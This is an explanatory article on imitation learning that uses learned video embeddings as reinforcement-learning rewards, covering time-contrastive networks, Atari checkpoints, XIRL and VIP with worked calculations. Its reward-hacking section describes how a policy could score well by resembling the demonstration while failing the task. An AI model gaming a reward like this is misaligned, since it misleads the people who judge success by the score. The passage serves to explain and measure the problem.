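# Self-supervised imitation learning: learned embeddings as a reward signal for reinforcement learning

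## Rewarding an agent for resembling a demonstration

Self-supervised imitation learning with an embedding reward teaches a machine a task from a recording of the task done well. A neural network converts the recording and each of the machine's attempts into lists of numbers. An attempt scores higher the closer its numbers are to the recording's, and over many attempts the machine adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Nobody has to write a formula for good performance or note down the motor commands behind the recorded behaviour. Most of the research concerns robots that learn from video, though researchers have also applied the method to generated video and to text.

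*Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "self-supervised imitation learning" differently, for navigation agents that imitate their own best past attempts.

### The vocabulary, on a pouring robot

In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) gave a robot arm with seven joints and a camera the task of pouring beads from one cup into another. The demonstration was a single video of a person pouring liquid into a cup.

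The arm improved by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At every moment the arm is in some state (the angles of its joints, what its camera shows) and must choose an action. It chooses using a policy, which Mu and Su (2023) define in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* as a function from the current state to the next action. A rollout is one attempt at pouring, from start to end. During the rollout the arm collects a reward, a number that measures how well the attempt is going, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward.

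Pouring has no built-in score to use as a reward, as a video game does, so the pouring experiment derived the reward from an encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image, a video or a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder in this experiment turned each camera image into 32 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a 32-dimensional space, so the distance between any two images can be calculated.

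Whether the distance between two embeddings is meaningful depends on how the encoder learned. Self-supervised training uses a task whose answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. Time-contrastive networks, for instance, use the time at which each frame was recorded. They learn to place two frames close together if two cameras shot them at the same instant, and farther apart if some time passed between them.

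### The procedure in four steps

1. Get an encoder. One can train it on unlabelled video or take one that somebody else has trained. Sermanet and colleagues used about an hour of footage for theirs: 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and 20 minutes of robot arms moving cups about. The robot footage mattered, because an encoder that has never processed a picture of a robot arm has no reason to place it near a human one.

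2. Embed the demonstration. The encoder processes the video frame by frame. One can keep the whole sequence of embeddings, or only that of the finished task, the goal embedding. With several demonstrations to hand, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, average the embeddings of all the last frames.

3. Score the agent's output. The same encoder processes what the robot's camera records during a rollout, and the reward is the distance to the demonstration with a minus sign in front, so that nearer is better. Some systems use a similarity instead of a distance.

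4. Train the policy on that score. Any reinforcement learning algorithm will do in principle. The pouring arm made ten rollouts, updated its policy, made ten more, and after ten such rounds it poured reliably.

The fourth step is easiest to follow in REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of the kind. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, derives its update from N rollouts as

gradient ≈ (1/N) × Σ over rollouts [ R × Σ over time steps ∇ log π(action | state) ]

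where R is the total reward of a rollout and π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to an action. Moving the policy's parameters along this gradient makes the actions of high-reward rollouts more probable. Embedding rewards are often negative throughout, being negative distances, and then the raw formula pushes every action down, the bad ones harder. A common variant first subtracts the average reward from R, so that a rollout better than the average counts as positive.

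The agent in these four steps does not have to be a robot. *Wan-R1* (2026) applies them to a model that generates video. A frozen, off-the-shelf image encoder processes the generated frames and the frames of a reference video from a remotely operated robot, and the reward depends on how closely the encoder's outputs match.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers instead of 32, and the goal embedding of the pouring video is (3, 4). In one rollout, the arm gets most of the beads into the cup, and the encoder maps the last camera image to (3, 3). In another, the arm misses the cup, and the encoder maps the last image to (6, 0).

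Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. For the good attempt it is √((3−3)² + (3−4)²) = 1, and for the bad one √((6−3)² + (0−4)²) = 5. The rewards are therefore −1 and −5.

Cosine similarity compares directions instead. It multiplies the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of their lengths (distances from the origin). The goal embedding has length 5. The good attempt scores (3×3 + 3×4) / (√18 × 5) ≈ 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, and the bad one scores (6×3 + 0×4) / (6 × 5) = 0.60.

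| Attempt | Embedding | Euclidean distance to (3, 4) | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most beads in the cup | (3, 3) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Misses the cup | (6, 0) | 5 | 0.60 |
| A third image | (6, 8) | 5 | 1.00 |

The two measures agree on the first two attempts but differ sharply on the third image. Its embedding points in exactly the same direction as the goal's but is twice as long, so it scores as badly as the miss by distance but perfectly by cosine. *Wan-R1* avoids this conflict by first scaling every embedding to length 1. The squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank any set of single images in the same order.

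### Why not compare the pixels

Subtracting one picture from the other would need no encoder, but the resulting reward would mostly measure the camera position, the background and the kind of arm. In the pouring task, the demonstration shows a human hand from one angle and the robot's camera shows a metal gripper from another, so nearly every pixel differs even when the arm pours perfectly. A full cup and an empty one, shot from the same place, differ only in a small patch. Sermanet and colleagues rule out tracking pixel values for this reason.

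An encoder reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Protopapa and colleagues tested several learned rewards on a simulated task, putting shoes in a box, by dividing the average total reward of successful attempts by that of failed ones. Because the rewards are negative distances, a ratio below 1 means that successes earned more reward than failures. XIRL, an earlier method whose encoder works on camera images, had a ratio of 0.898. When they changed the colours of the scene and its objects without changing the reward, the ratio rose to 1.759, so failures earned more than successes. GORDON's own encoder works on a list of objects and their positions, and its ratio stayed at 0.629 because it doesn't use colour. However, the positions came from the simulator, which isn't available in a real kitchen. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the same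 weakness in existing video-based rewards generally, which can respond to visual distractors instead of the task.

### When to choose this method

The usual alternative is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. It is simple and needs no trial and error on the robot, so it is probably the first thing to try when recorded actions are plentiful. A video of a person does not come with recorded actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists frames and timestamps as the normal contents of human video and says that actions must be inferred. Even then, a human wrist movement is not a command to a robot's motors. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the presence or absence of actions as its main dividing line, calling data with actions "demonstrations" and data without them "observations".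 Papers on embedding rewards mostly ignore this usage.

Behaviour cloning has a second weakness, which more video would not fix. When the policy makes a small error, it arrives in a state slightly unlike any in the recordings. Its next error is likely to be larger, so it drifts further from anything the expert showed it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the standard solution, an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the learner retrains on those labels. This requires an expert to be available during training. An agent with an embedding reward practises in the states it reaches by itself, and the reward is available there too, although the encoder may be less reliable on images unlike those it learned from.

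Inverse reinforcement learning also turns demonstrations into a reward. It searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on it. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's, so the algorithm needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this approach indirect and potentially slow, since many such algorithms run a complete round of reinforcement learning each time they revise the reward. In a broad sense, an embedding reward belongs to the same family, but it avoids the ambiguity by defining the reward as closeness to the demonstration in a particular embedding space, fixed before the policy begins training.

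Ho and Ermon proposed a different shortcut, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the agent earns more reward when the discriminator rates its pairs as more likely to be the expert's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives a typical formula, r = −ln(1 − D), where D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to "expert". If D is 0.5 the reward is about 0.69, and if D is 0.9 it is about 2.3. The two networks train in alternation, so the reward changes as the agent improves. The original GAIL needs the expert's actions, but *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) needs only pairs of successive states. With one human video and a robot, a discriminator could separate the two by the look of the hand and ignore the pouring. A frozen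 encoder is not being trained to separate them, and one can check its scores on recorded attempts before policy training begins. However, its mistakes also do not change while the policy trains.

The remaining option is to write the reward by hand. This can work very well if the relevant quantities are measurable, and the reward can still use a demonstration. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) rewards a robot hand for keeping an object close to the position and orientation it had in a human demonstration, without using an embedding. Writing a reward by hand is harder when the quantities can't be measured outside a simulator, or when the task has several stages. Protopapa and colleagues compared their learned reward, GORDON, with hand-written ones that read the simulator's internal state. On two short tasks, the hand-written reward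 led to success every time, against 92.5% and 98.8% for GORDON. On four longer tasks, a single hand-written reward never produced a complete success. Splitting each task into stages by hand, with a reward for each, raised the average to 49.0%. GORDON, which finds the stages from how its own reward changes over time, reached 74.4%. Better hand-written rewards might be possible, and GORDON's reward includes a trained success detector as well as a distance.

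### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is what the developers want but training cannot use directly, from the proxy that training can use. Hacking occurs when training shifts the agent towards outputs that score well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. Hand-written rewards can also be hacked.

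An embedding reward uses resemblance to the demonstration as a proxy for task success, which here means getting the beads into the cup. The two usually go together, or the method would never work. But an encoder that compresses an image into 32 numbers must give many different images the same or nearly the same embedding. This is partly intended, since a human pour and a robot pour should have similar embeddings, but nothing guarantees that a failed pour will have a very different one. An arm that spills the beads on the way, then holds its cup over the target at the right tilt, could produce an image very like the last frame of the demonstration. A failed attempt that the reward scores as progress or success is a false positive.

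A few false positives matter more in reinforcement learning than they would if the reward were used only to grade finished work, because training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. If the failed pour is easier to find than a successful one and earns nearly as much reward, the policy may settle on it.

In their work on GORDON, Protopapa and colleagues note that several states may lie close to the goal embedding and still fail the task. When they trained on distance alone, the robot opened the shoe box in 86.4% of trials but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% and the second in none. Adding a bonus from the success detector raised these figures to 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0%. These results are not clear evidence of reward hacking, because the distance may simply have given too little guidance near the end. But a rising reward was poor evidence of a finished task, so researchers have to measure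 success separately. Sermanet and colleagues did so in their pouring experiment by weighing the beads in the receiving cup after every rollout, and they did not use that weight in the reward.

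## Training an embedding on unlabelled video

Whether a failed pour earns less than a successful one depends on which differences between images the encoder preserves. Self-supervised training on video groups images mostly by when they were recorded, and the encoder tends to discard differences within a group and preserve differences between groups. Between 2017 and 2021, three research teams applied this to three kinds of video, and the kind of video largely determined where each reward worked.

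### Time-contrastive networks

Sermanet and colleagues filmed their pouring videos with two smartphones, using an app to keep the recordings synchronised. One phone recorded from the pourer's point of view, while a second person moved the other around freely.

Training draws three frames at a time. The anchor comes from one phone. The positive is the frame that the other phone recorded at the same instant, and the negative comes from the same sequence a little earlier or later. Writing f(x) for the embedding of image x, the objective is

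‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

The 0.2 is the margin. Suppose the squared distance from the anchor is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative. The negative is farther away by only 0.1, which is 0.1 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1. Training then pulls the positive closer to the anchor and pushes the negative away. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and these three frames have no further effect on training.

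The anchor and the positive show the same moment but differ in viewpoint, scale, lighting, blur and background, and an object visible in one may be hidden in the other. Pulling them together trains the encoder to discard these differences. The negative prevents the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, which would otherwise match the anchor and the positive perfectly. It usually shows the same room, cup and hand as the anchor, so the encoder can separate the two only by the state of the pour, such as the tilt of the bottle or the level of the liquid.

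The term "self-supervised" needs qualifying here, because Sermanet and colleagues started from a network already trained to classify the labelled photographs of ImageNet and added further layers to it. The training therefore relied on some human labels, though none about pouring. Nothing in the objective links a human hand to a robot gripper, because all three frames come from one sequence. Sermanet and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the two lined up anyway, and guessed that objects with similar functions also share some of their appearance.

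The reward compares the robot's image at time step t with frame t of the demonstration:

R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(γ + ‖w − v‖²)

Here v is the embedding of the demonstration frame, w is the embedding of the robot's image, α and β are weights that the researchers set by trial, and γ is a small constant. With α = β = 1 and γ = 0.001, a small step closer improves the squared term 20 times as fast as the square-root term when the embeddings are 10 apart. When they are 0.1 apart, the squared term improves at a rate of only 0.2 per unit of distance, and the square-root term at about 0.95. The squared term thus produces large policy updates early in training, and the square-root term still rewards precision near the end. Because the formula pairs frames by time step, an arm that pours correctly but two seconds late loses reward throughout.

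Sermanet and colleagues repeated the successful pouring experiment with three other encoders. One used plain ImageNet features. Another, shuffle and learn, was trained to detect whether frames were in the right order. The third was a single-camera version of their own method, which takes a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor as the positive and a frame more than 0.4 seconds away as the negative. None of the three got the arm to pour, even though the last two were trained on the same footage as the two-camera encoder.

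This is strong evidence that the encoder matters, but it comes from four runs per encoder on one arm. The policy also received the embedding as an input, alongside the arm's joint angles and velocities, so a poor encoder may have harmed the policy's input as well as its reward. For every encoder, the researchers made learning easier by setting the arm to explore most with its wrist. With a different human demonstration, the two-camera encoder succeeded again but took 20 rounds instead of 10.

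### Checking an encoder before training a policy

Alignment error tests an encoder using only recorded videos and a few labels, which takes fewer resources than running a robot. A person marks key events in each test video, such as the first frame in which liquid flows. For any frame in one video, the labels then give the corresponding position in another. The encoder's match is the frame in the second video with the nearest embedding. Alignment error is the gap between these two positions, as a fraction of the length of the target segment.

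Suppose the hand holds the bottle from frame 0 to frame 100 in one video and from frame 0 to frame 200 in another. Frame 50 is halfway through the first, so its counterpart is frame 100 of the second. If the nearest embedding belongs to frame 130, the error is 30/200, or 15%.

| Encoder | Alignment error | Did the arm learn to pour? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive, two cameras | 18.8% | Yes |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8% | No |
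| Time-contrastive, one camera | 25.8% | No |
| A frame picked at random | 28.1% | (not an encoder) |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | No |

ImageNet features did slightly worse than picking frames at random. They come from a network trained to name objects, and a cup keeps the same name throughout a pour. The type of encoder with the lowest error was also the only one that worked on the robot, which is some evidence that the error is a useful measure. But the table doesn't show how low the error must be for an encoder to work on the robot, because the encoders in the table trained on 11 minutes of people pouring, whereas the robot's encoder trained on about an hour of more varied footage.

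An average error can also hide a high error on the property that matters most. Sermanet and colleagues tested whether a frame and its nearest match in another video agreed on particular facts. Their encoder was wrong 7.8% of the time about whether the hand was touching the container. It was wrong 31.5% of the time about whether the receiving cup had liquid in it, compared with 48.4% for a random frame. Liquid in the cup is the fact closest to task success, yet it was among those the encoder captured worst. The arm still learned to pour, probably because following the demonstrator's motion in the right place is enough to get the beads into the cup. Such errors would matter more in a task where the right motion can still produce the wrong result.

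Those test clips lasted about five seconds each. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019) tried the method on demonstrations several minutes long, in which people remotely operated a robot arm to spread towels and clothes flat on a table. Embedding distances between frames far apart in time were not meaningful.

The loss may explain why. It only requires a negative to be farther from the anchor than a positive is, by at least the margin. A frame from two minutes later can satisfy this at any distance beyond the margin, so the loss does not put distant moments in order. Mandlekar and colleagues modified the method by cutting each demonstration into chunks of equal length. They applied one triplet loss to neighbouring frames within a chunk and another to frames from neighbouring chunks, and added a term that pulled the final frames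 of all demonstrations together. In the resulting embedding space, frames with a nearly flat towel lay close to the finished state, and frames in which the robot held the towel in the air lay far from it. Their evidence for this was a curve for one demonstration rather than a policy trained on the reward.

### Atari games from YouTube

Few videos come with a synchronised second view. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary recordings of people playing old video games. The recordings differed from the researchers' emulator in size, resolution and colour, and some had overlaid text or pictures. No two players made the same moves, so the recordings had no matching frames whose embeddings could be pulled together.

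"Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube" replaces the triplets with a classification task. The encoder embeds two inputs from the same video, each a stack of four consecutive frames, and a small second network classifies the gap between them as 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames. The embedding must contain fine details of movement to predict short gaps, and some information about progress through the game to predict long ones. Unlike the single-camera triplet loss, this method doesn't require tuning a margin or the width of the neighbourhood that counts as "close".

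In a companion task, the network predicts the time gap between a video frame and a snippet of the soundtrack. Atari games play distinctive sounds when the character jumps, picks something up or scores, so this task favours features connected with those events. Aytar and colleagues found that adding the task increased the encoder's response to key items and to the display of what the player is carrying. The emulator gives the agent no sound, but the reward uses only the image half of the encoder.

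Three videos per game, each between three and ten minutes long, were enough to train the encoder. For the reward, the researchers embedded a single further video and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. After centring the embeddings on zero and scaling them to length 1, they paid the agent

r = 0.5 if the dot product of its embedding and the checkpoint's exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The agent had to collect the checkpoints in soft order, meaning that after checkpoint n it could collect either n + 1 or n + 2, so it could skip one but not jump to the end. A ten-minute video of 9,000 frames has about 560 checkpoints, and following it all the way would earn a total reward of roughly 280. Unlike the pouring arm, the agent did not have to keep the player's pace.

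Montezuma's Revenge was reputedly the hardest of the games. Its first points are about 100 steps from the start, and an agent exploring at random almost never reaches them. The table gives mean scores over 200 games for the best policy in each setting.

| Game | Average human | Checkpoint reward only | Checkpoint and game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
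| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

The middle column shows the results of training with the embedding reward and without the game score. These agents exceeded the average human on all three games. Without the checkpoint reward, the same learning algorithm scored nothing in Pitfall! or Montezuma's Revenge. With checkpoints in pixel space, it made some progress in Private Eye but none in the other two games.

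However, the people in the videos played much better than average, so the average human is a lenient standard for the agents. The Private Eye videos had high scores of 101,500 to 101,800, so the agent came close to its demonstrators without passing them, as one would expect of an imitator. Aytar and colleagues also trained agents on checkpoints from three videos of Montezuma's Revenge. All three agents cleared the first level, and the best result came from the video that looked least like the emulator, which suggests that the encoder had learned to discard differences in appearance.

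### Cycle-consistency

Aytar and colleagues introduced a measure that, unlike alignment error, does not require anyone to label key events. Each frame in one video is matched to the frame with the nearest embedding in a second video, which is then matched back to the nearest frame in the first. The original frame is cycle-consistent if the second match is the same frame or one directly before or after it. The score is the percentage of frames that are cycle-consistent.

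Suppose an encoder outputs one number per frame, and two five-frame videos each show a different person pouring a drink. The frames of the second video have the embeddings 3, 44, 65, 92 and 4.

| Frame in the first video | Embedding | Nearest in the second video | Nearest back in the first | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bottle on table, cup empty | 0 | Frame 1 (3) | Frame 1 | Yes |
| 2. Bottle lifted | 40 | Frame 2 (44) | Frame 2 | Yes |
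| 3. Bottle tilted | 70 | Frame 3 (65) | Frame 3 | Yes |
| 4. Liquid flowing | 90 | Frame 4 (92) | Frame 4 | Yes |
| 5. Bottle on table, cup full | 10 | Frame 5 (4) | Frame 1 | No |

The score is 80%. This encoder barely distinguishes a full cup from an empty one, so an arm trained with a reward built on it would receive almost as much reward for never starting the task as for finishing it.

Aytar and colleagues tested cycle-consistency on a held-out Montezuma's Revenge video, and the encoder trained on both tasks scored 44.2%. Training on time gaps between frames alone gave 42.0%, frames and sound alone 41.7%, a single-camera time-contrastive network 32.2%, and raw pixels 30.5%. A stricter version of the test, which sends each frame on a round trip through two other videos in both directions, separated the combined encoder from pixels much more clearly, at 27.5% against 8.4%. Most frames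 fail both tests even with the combined encoder, so an encoder can support a successful policy without passing on most frames. The reward's soft checkpoint order and tolerant matching threshold probably help, since the agent doesn't need to match any particular frame exactly.

Cycle-consistency cannot detect an encoder that places the second video's frames in reverse, with its last frame beside the first video's first, because every frame would still cycle back to itself and the score would be perfect. Kendall's tau, which *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) uses to compare encoders, would detect this. It compares the order of every pair of frames in one video with the order of their nearest neighbours in the other. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is −1 for the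 reversed encoder. In the table above, tau is a perfect 1 because each frame's nearest neighbour is the right one, so it does not detect the confusion over the full cup. It is therefore worth computing both measures. Neither works well on videos with repeated frames, as Dwibedi and colleagues acknowledge for tau.

### XIRL: one reward for different bodies

Dwibedi and colleagues turned the cycle-consistency test into a training objective. The original test cannot serve as one, because it picks a single nearest frame. A slight change to the encoder usually leaves that choice as it was and occasionally makes it jump, so there is no gradient to follow. Their version replaces each choice with a weighted average:

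1. Pick frame t in one video, and compute the squared distance from its embedding to every frame of a second video.

2. Give each of those frames the weight e^(−squared distance), scale the weights to sum to 1, and average the embeddings with these weights. The result is the soft nearest neighbour.

3. Weight the frames of the first video in the same way, by their distance from the soft nearest neighbour.

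4. Average the frame numbers of the first video with these weights. This gives μ, the frame at which the round trip is expected to end, and the loss is (μ − t)².

Suppose the first video has three frames with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and the soft nearest neighbour of frame 1 has embedding 1. Its squared distances to the three frames are 1, 1 and 9, so frames 1 and 2 each get a weight of almost exactly one half and frame 3 gets almost none. The estimated frame index is therefore μ ≈ 1.5 instead of 1, and the loss is about 0.25. Training adjusts the embeddings to reduce this ambiguity.

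Dwibedi and colleagues got better results by also dividing the loss by the variance of the weights' positions and adding a penalty on wide spreads. On videos of pouring, this raised Kendall's tau from 0.61 to 0.85. When they trained encoders from scratch, the method scored 0.75 on the same videos, against 0.66 for a single-camera time-contrastive network. When both started from ImageNet features, the time-contrastive network scored slightly higher, at 0.87 against 0.85, and combining the two losses gave 0.88. The method therefore has a clear advantage over time-contrastive training only when no pretrained network is available. It compares different videos directly, whereas the triplet loss and the time-gap task compare frames within a single video.

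That comparison is useful when the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A hand can scoop up five at once, while a gripper with two fingers may have to carry them one by one. The two videos have different lengths and few matching frames, but they share some states on the way to the same end. Training on cycle-consistency pushes the encoder to find those states. *XIRL* uses the simple squared loss from step 4.

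Their reward drops the idea of following a particular video. The goal embedding g is the mean embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward at state s is

r(s) = −(1/κ) × ‖φ(s) − g‖²

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image. The scale κ is the average distance between the first frame of a demonstration and the goal, which keeps the rewards in a range that suits the learning algorithm. There is no time step in the formula, so a slow body loses nothing by comparison with a fast one's schedule.

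The main test was a simulated sweeping task in two dimensions, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a target zone. Zakka and colleagues built four bodies for the agent: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper with two arms. The longest stick can sweep up all the debris in one pass and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. Each body had 1,000 demonstrations. In each of four experiments, the researchers trained the encoder on three bodies and used it to reward the fourth, which was not in its training data.

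With XIRL's reward, agents with each of the four unseen bodies learned to sweep, and they learned faster than with rewards from a single-camera time-contrastive network, a classifier that recognises final frames, or LIFS, an older method for matching different bodies. They also learned at least as quickly as with the true reward, which is the fraction of debris in the zone. This is plausible because the true reward stays at zero until a piece of debris reaches the zone, whereas the distance to the goal embedding starts to shrink as soon as the agent pushes something in the right direction.

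This experiment was easier than a real one in several ways. The demonstrations came from policies that the researchers had trained on the true reward, and they discarded any that failed. The policy received the exact positions of the debris, and only the reward depended on images. The comparison also used a simplified version of Sermanet and colleagues' time-contrastive network, which had one camera and used the distance to the goal instead of following a demonstration. Zakka and colleagues also trained an encoder on real videos of people pushing an object and used it to teach a simulated arm, with better sample efficiency than RLV, an earlier method that needed hand-labelled pairs of matching frames. They did not train a policy on a physical robot.

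*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) made the sweeping task harder by varying the look of the scene during policy training. With XIRL's reward, the gripper succeeded 35% of the time and the long stick 56%. The researchers then kept the cycle-consistency objective but gave the encoder the boxes around the objects and the distances between them instead of the image. Success rose to 58% for the gripper and 99% for the long stick.

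The gap was wider on a physical arm. The encoders had trained on videos of people with varied objects, and the policies in simulation.

| Task on the physical arm (15 trials each) | XIRL | Kumar and colleagues' object-based encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26% | 86% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 27% | 60% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 53% |

Since the objective was the same, the weakness lies in what the image encoder preserves. Kumar and colleagues found that XIRL's reward stayed low even in successful episodes, because the goal embedding came from scenes that looked different. The reward also indicated progress in a failed push where the cube had not moved towards the goal. In Protopapa and colleagues' test, XIRL's reward favoured failures after recolouring, which supports the same conclusion. XIRL's training already included random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation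 and hue of each video, so mild variation of this kind is evidently not enough.

### Time gaps and short clips since 2025

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the most direct descendant of the YouTube study, predicts the time gap between two frames as a signed number. Given frames u and v from a video of T frames, its network is trained to output (v − u)/(T − 1). In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 10 to frame 30 counts as 0.2, and going from frame 30 to frame 10 counts as −0.2. Reversing any pair therefore gives the network an example of going backwards, which the demonstrations never show. The reward at each step is the network's prediction for two neighbouring frames, so short gaps appear more often in training than long ones. Unlike the embedding rewards above, this reward comes from a trained output layer rather than a distance.

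Liu and colleagues gave the method 100 videos for each of ten simulated manipulation tasks and added a signal for when the agent succeeds. After 200,000 interactions per task, the agent succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten. The learned reward and the success signal together did better than the simulator's hand-written reward, but the result doesn't show how well the learned reward would work alone. Liu and colleagues say that time-contrastive networks enforce only coarse temporal consistency, which is in line with what Mandlekar and colleagues found on long recordings. Liu and colleagues also criticise VIP, a later encoder built on a related objective, as difficult to train reliably.

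Their own method has trouble with back-and-forth motion. Suppose a hand reaches into a drawer, puts something down and withdraws. The camera records the same image twice, four steps from the end on the way in and one step from the end on the way out. A network that receives single frames can only predict the average, 2.5, which is wrong both times. This is the same problem as the full cup in the cycle-consistency example. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network a short history of frames.

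Comparing clips instead of frames is an old idea in this field. In *Visual Imitation with Reinforcement Learning using Recurrent Siamese Networks*, Berseth and Pal (2019) found that simulated humanoids learned better policies on average from distances between motion sequences than from a single-frame equivalent of the time-contrastive network. *RARM* (2026) applies clip comparison to robot manipulation, using clips of five frames. Its negatives include the anchor clip played backwards, which the encoder can distinguish from the original only by its motion. The system then locates the agent's recent behaviour along one reference demonstration and rewards only forward progress that it estimates with confidence.

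### Data and nuisances

The three older recipes need quite different footage, and each encoder's blind spots follow from what varied in it.

| | Time-contrastive, two cameras | Time gaps, with sound | XIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage for the encoder | About an hour around one task, from synchronised cameras, with some of the robot | Three ordinary videos per game | Many successful videos of one task by several bodies (3,000 in the sweeping test) |
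| Demonstration for the reward | One video, followed step by step | One video, cut into checkpoints | The last frames of all the videos |
| What it learned to ignore | Viewpoint, scale, lighting, blur, background | Colour, resolution, overlaid text | Body shape, speed, choice of strategy |
| What could still mislead it | A different pace; a body absent from the footage | A new body or camera angle, which never occurred in training | New colours, textures and objects |

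For someone who can record new video of a robot, adding a second camera is probably the easiest improvement on this list. On the same footage, Sermanet and colleagues' two-camera encoder reached a better result than the single-camera one in a fifteenth of the training time. Where only existing video is available, the time-gap task places the fewest requirements on the footage. XIRL suits a task that many people or machines have already performed well on camera, because even one failed attempt among the demonstrations shifts the average of the last frames. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) explores a way around this by grouping the videos by quality and applying cycle-consistency within each group, but this requires someone to grade the videos.

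Failures in the video also matter because a policy in training produces mostly failed attempts, which the encoder has to embed. Sermanet and colleagues deliberately included spills in their footage. XIRL's encoder was trained only on successful attempts, so it has to extrapolate to embed a failed one.

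## Using a pretrained encoder or a trained reward model

Most of the encoders described so far learned from footage that somebody had to collect for one task. Another option is to freeze an encoder already trained on a large, varied collection of images or videos and use its distances as they are. One such encoder can serve many tasks, and each task requires footage only of the goal.

A pretrained encoder may discard information the task depends on, as ImageNet features did in the pouring experiment. Until 2022, robotics researchers used off-the-shelf encoders mostly to provide input to the policy. The reward came from a simulator, or the policy copied recorded actions and needed no reward.

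### VIP: human video as a goal-reaching problem

In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder so that distances between its embeddings would work as rewards on unfamiliar tasks. Their method, VIP, used about 72,000 short clips from Ego4D, a collection of head-camera footage that shows people doing everyday activities and contains no robots.

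VIP treats each clip as a successful attempt to reach its last frame, with the person in the clip as the agent. Each step short of the goal gets a reward of −1. The value of a frame is the total reward still to come, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ of 0.98 per step. Without discounting, the value would be minus the number of steps left. With it, the value is −1 one step from the end, −1.98 two steps from the end, and about −31.8 fifty steps from the end.

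Learning to reach goals normally requires a record of the actions, which video lacks. Ma and colleagues avoided this requirement by using Fenchel duality, a technique from convex optimisation that converts the search for the best policy into a search for a value function. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, the converted problem doesn't include the actions. They then defined the value of a frame as minus the distance between its embedding and the last frame's, so learning the value function and training the encoder became the same task.

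Writing d(x) for the distance from frame x to the last frame of its clip, the loss is

(1 − γ) × average of d(first frame) + log( average of e^(1 + γ × d(next frame) − d(frame)) )

The first average is over clips and the second is over pairs of neighbouring frames. This version of the equation follows the researchers' code. The version in their main text has the opposite signs on the last two distances, which is probably a mistake, because the exponent would then not be zero when the distances match the number of steps.

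The first term pulls the opening frame of a clip towards its final frame. This is the reverse of what time-contrastive training does with distant frames. The second term works against the first. It shrinks when a frame is farther from the goal than the next frame is, by about one step. Because it averages exponentials, a single step in the wrong direction outweighs several good ones. The effect is visible in a clip of four frames:

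| | First frame | Second | Third | Last | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances shrink steadily | 2.94 | 1.98 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Middle two distances swapped | 2.94 | 1 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both versions start at the same distance from the goal, so the first term is 0.06 in each. In the steady version all three exponents are zero, so the second term is zero. In the swapped version the exponents are about −0.96, 1.94 and −0.98, and the middle one accounts for nine tenths of the sum. Training therefore favours embeddings in which progress is spread evenly over the clip.

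The loss also links each frame's distance to the next frame's, all the way to the goal, which the triplet loss does not do. Ma and colleagues prove that distances matching the true values shrink at every step of the shortest route to the goal. This is an idealisation, because people in videos do not take exactly the shortest route.

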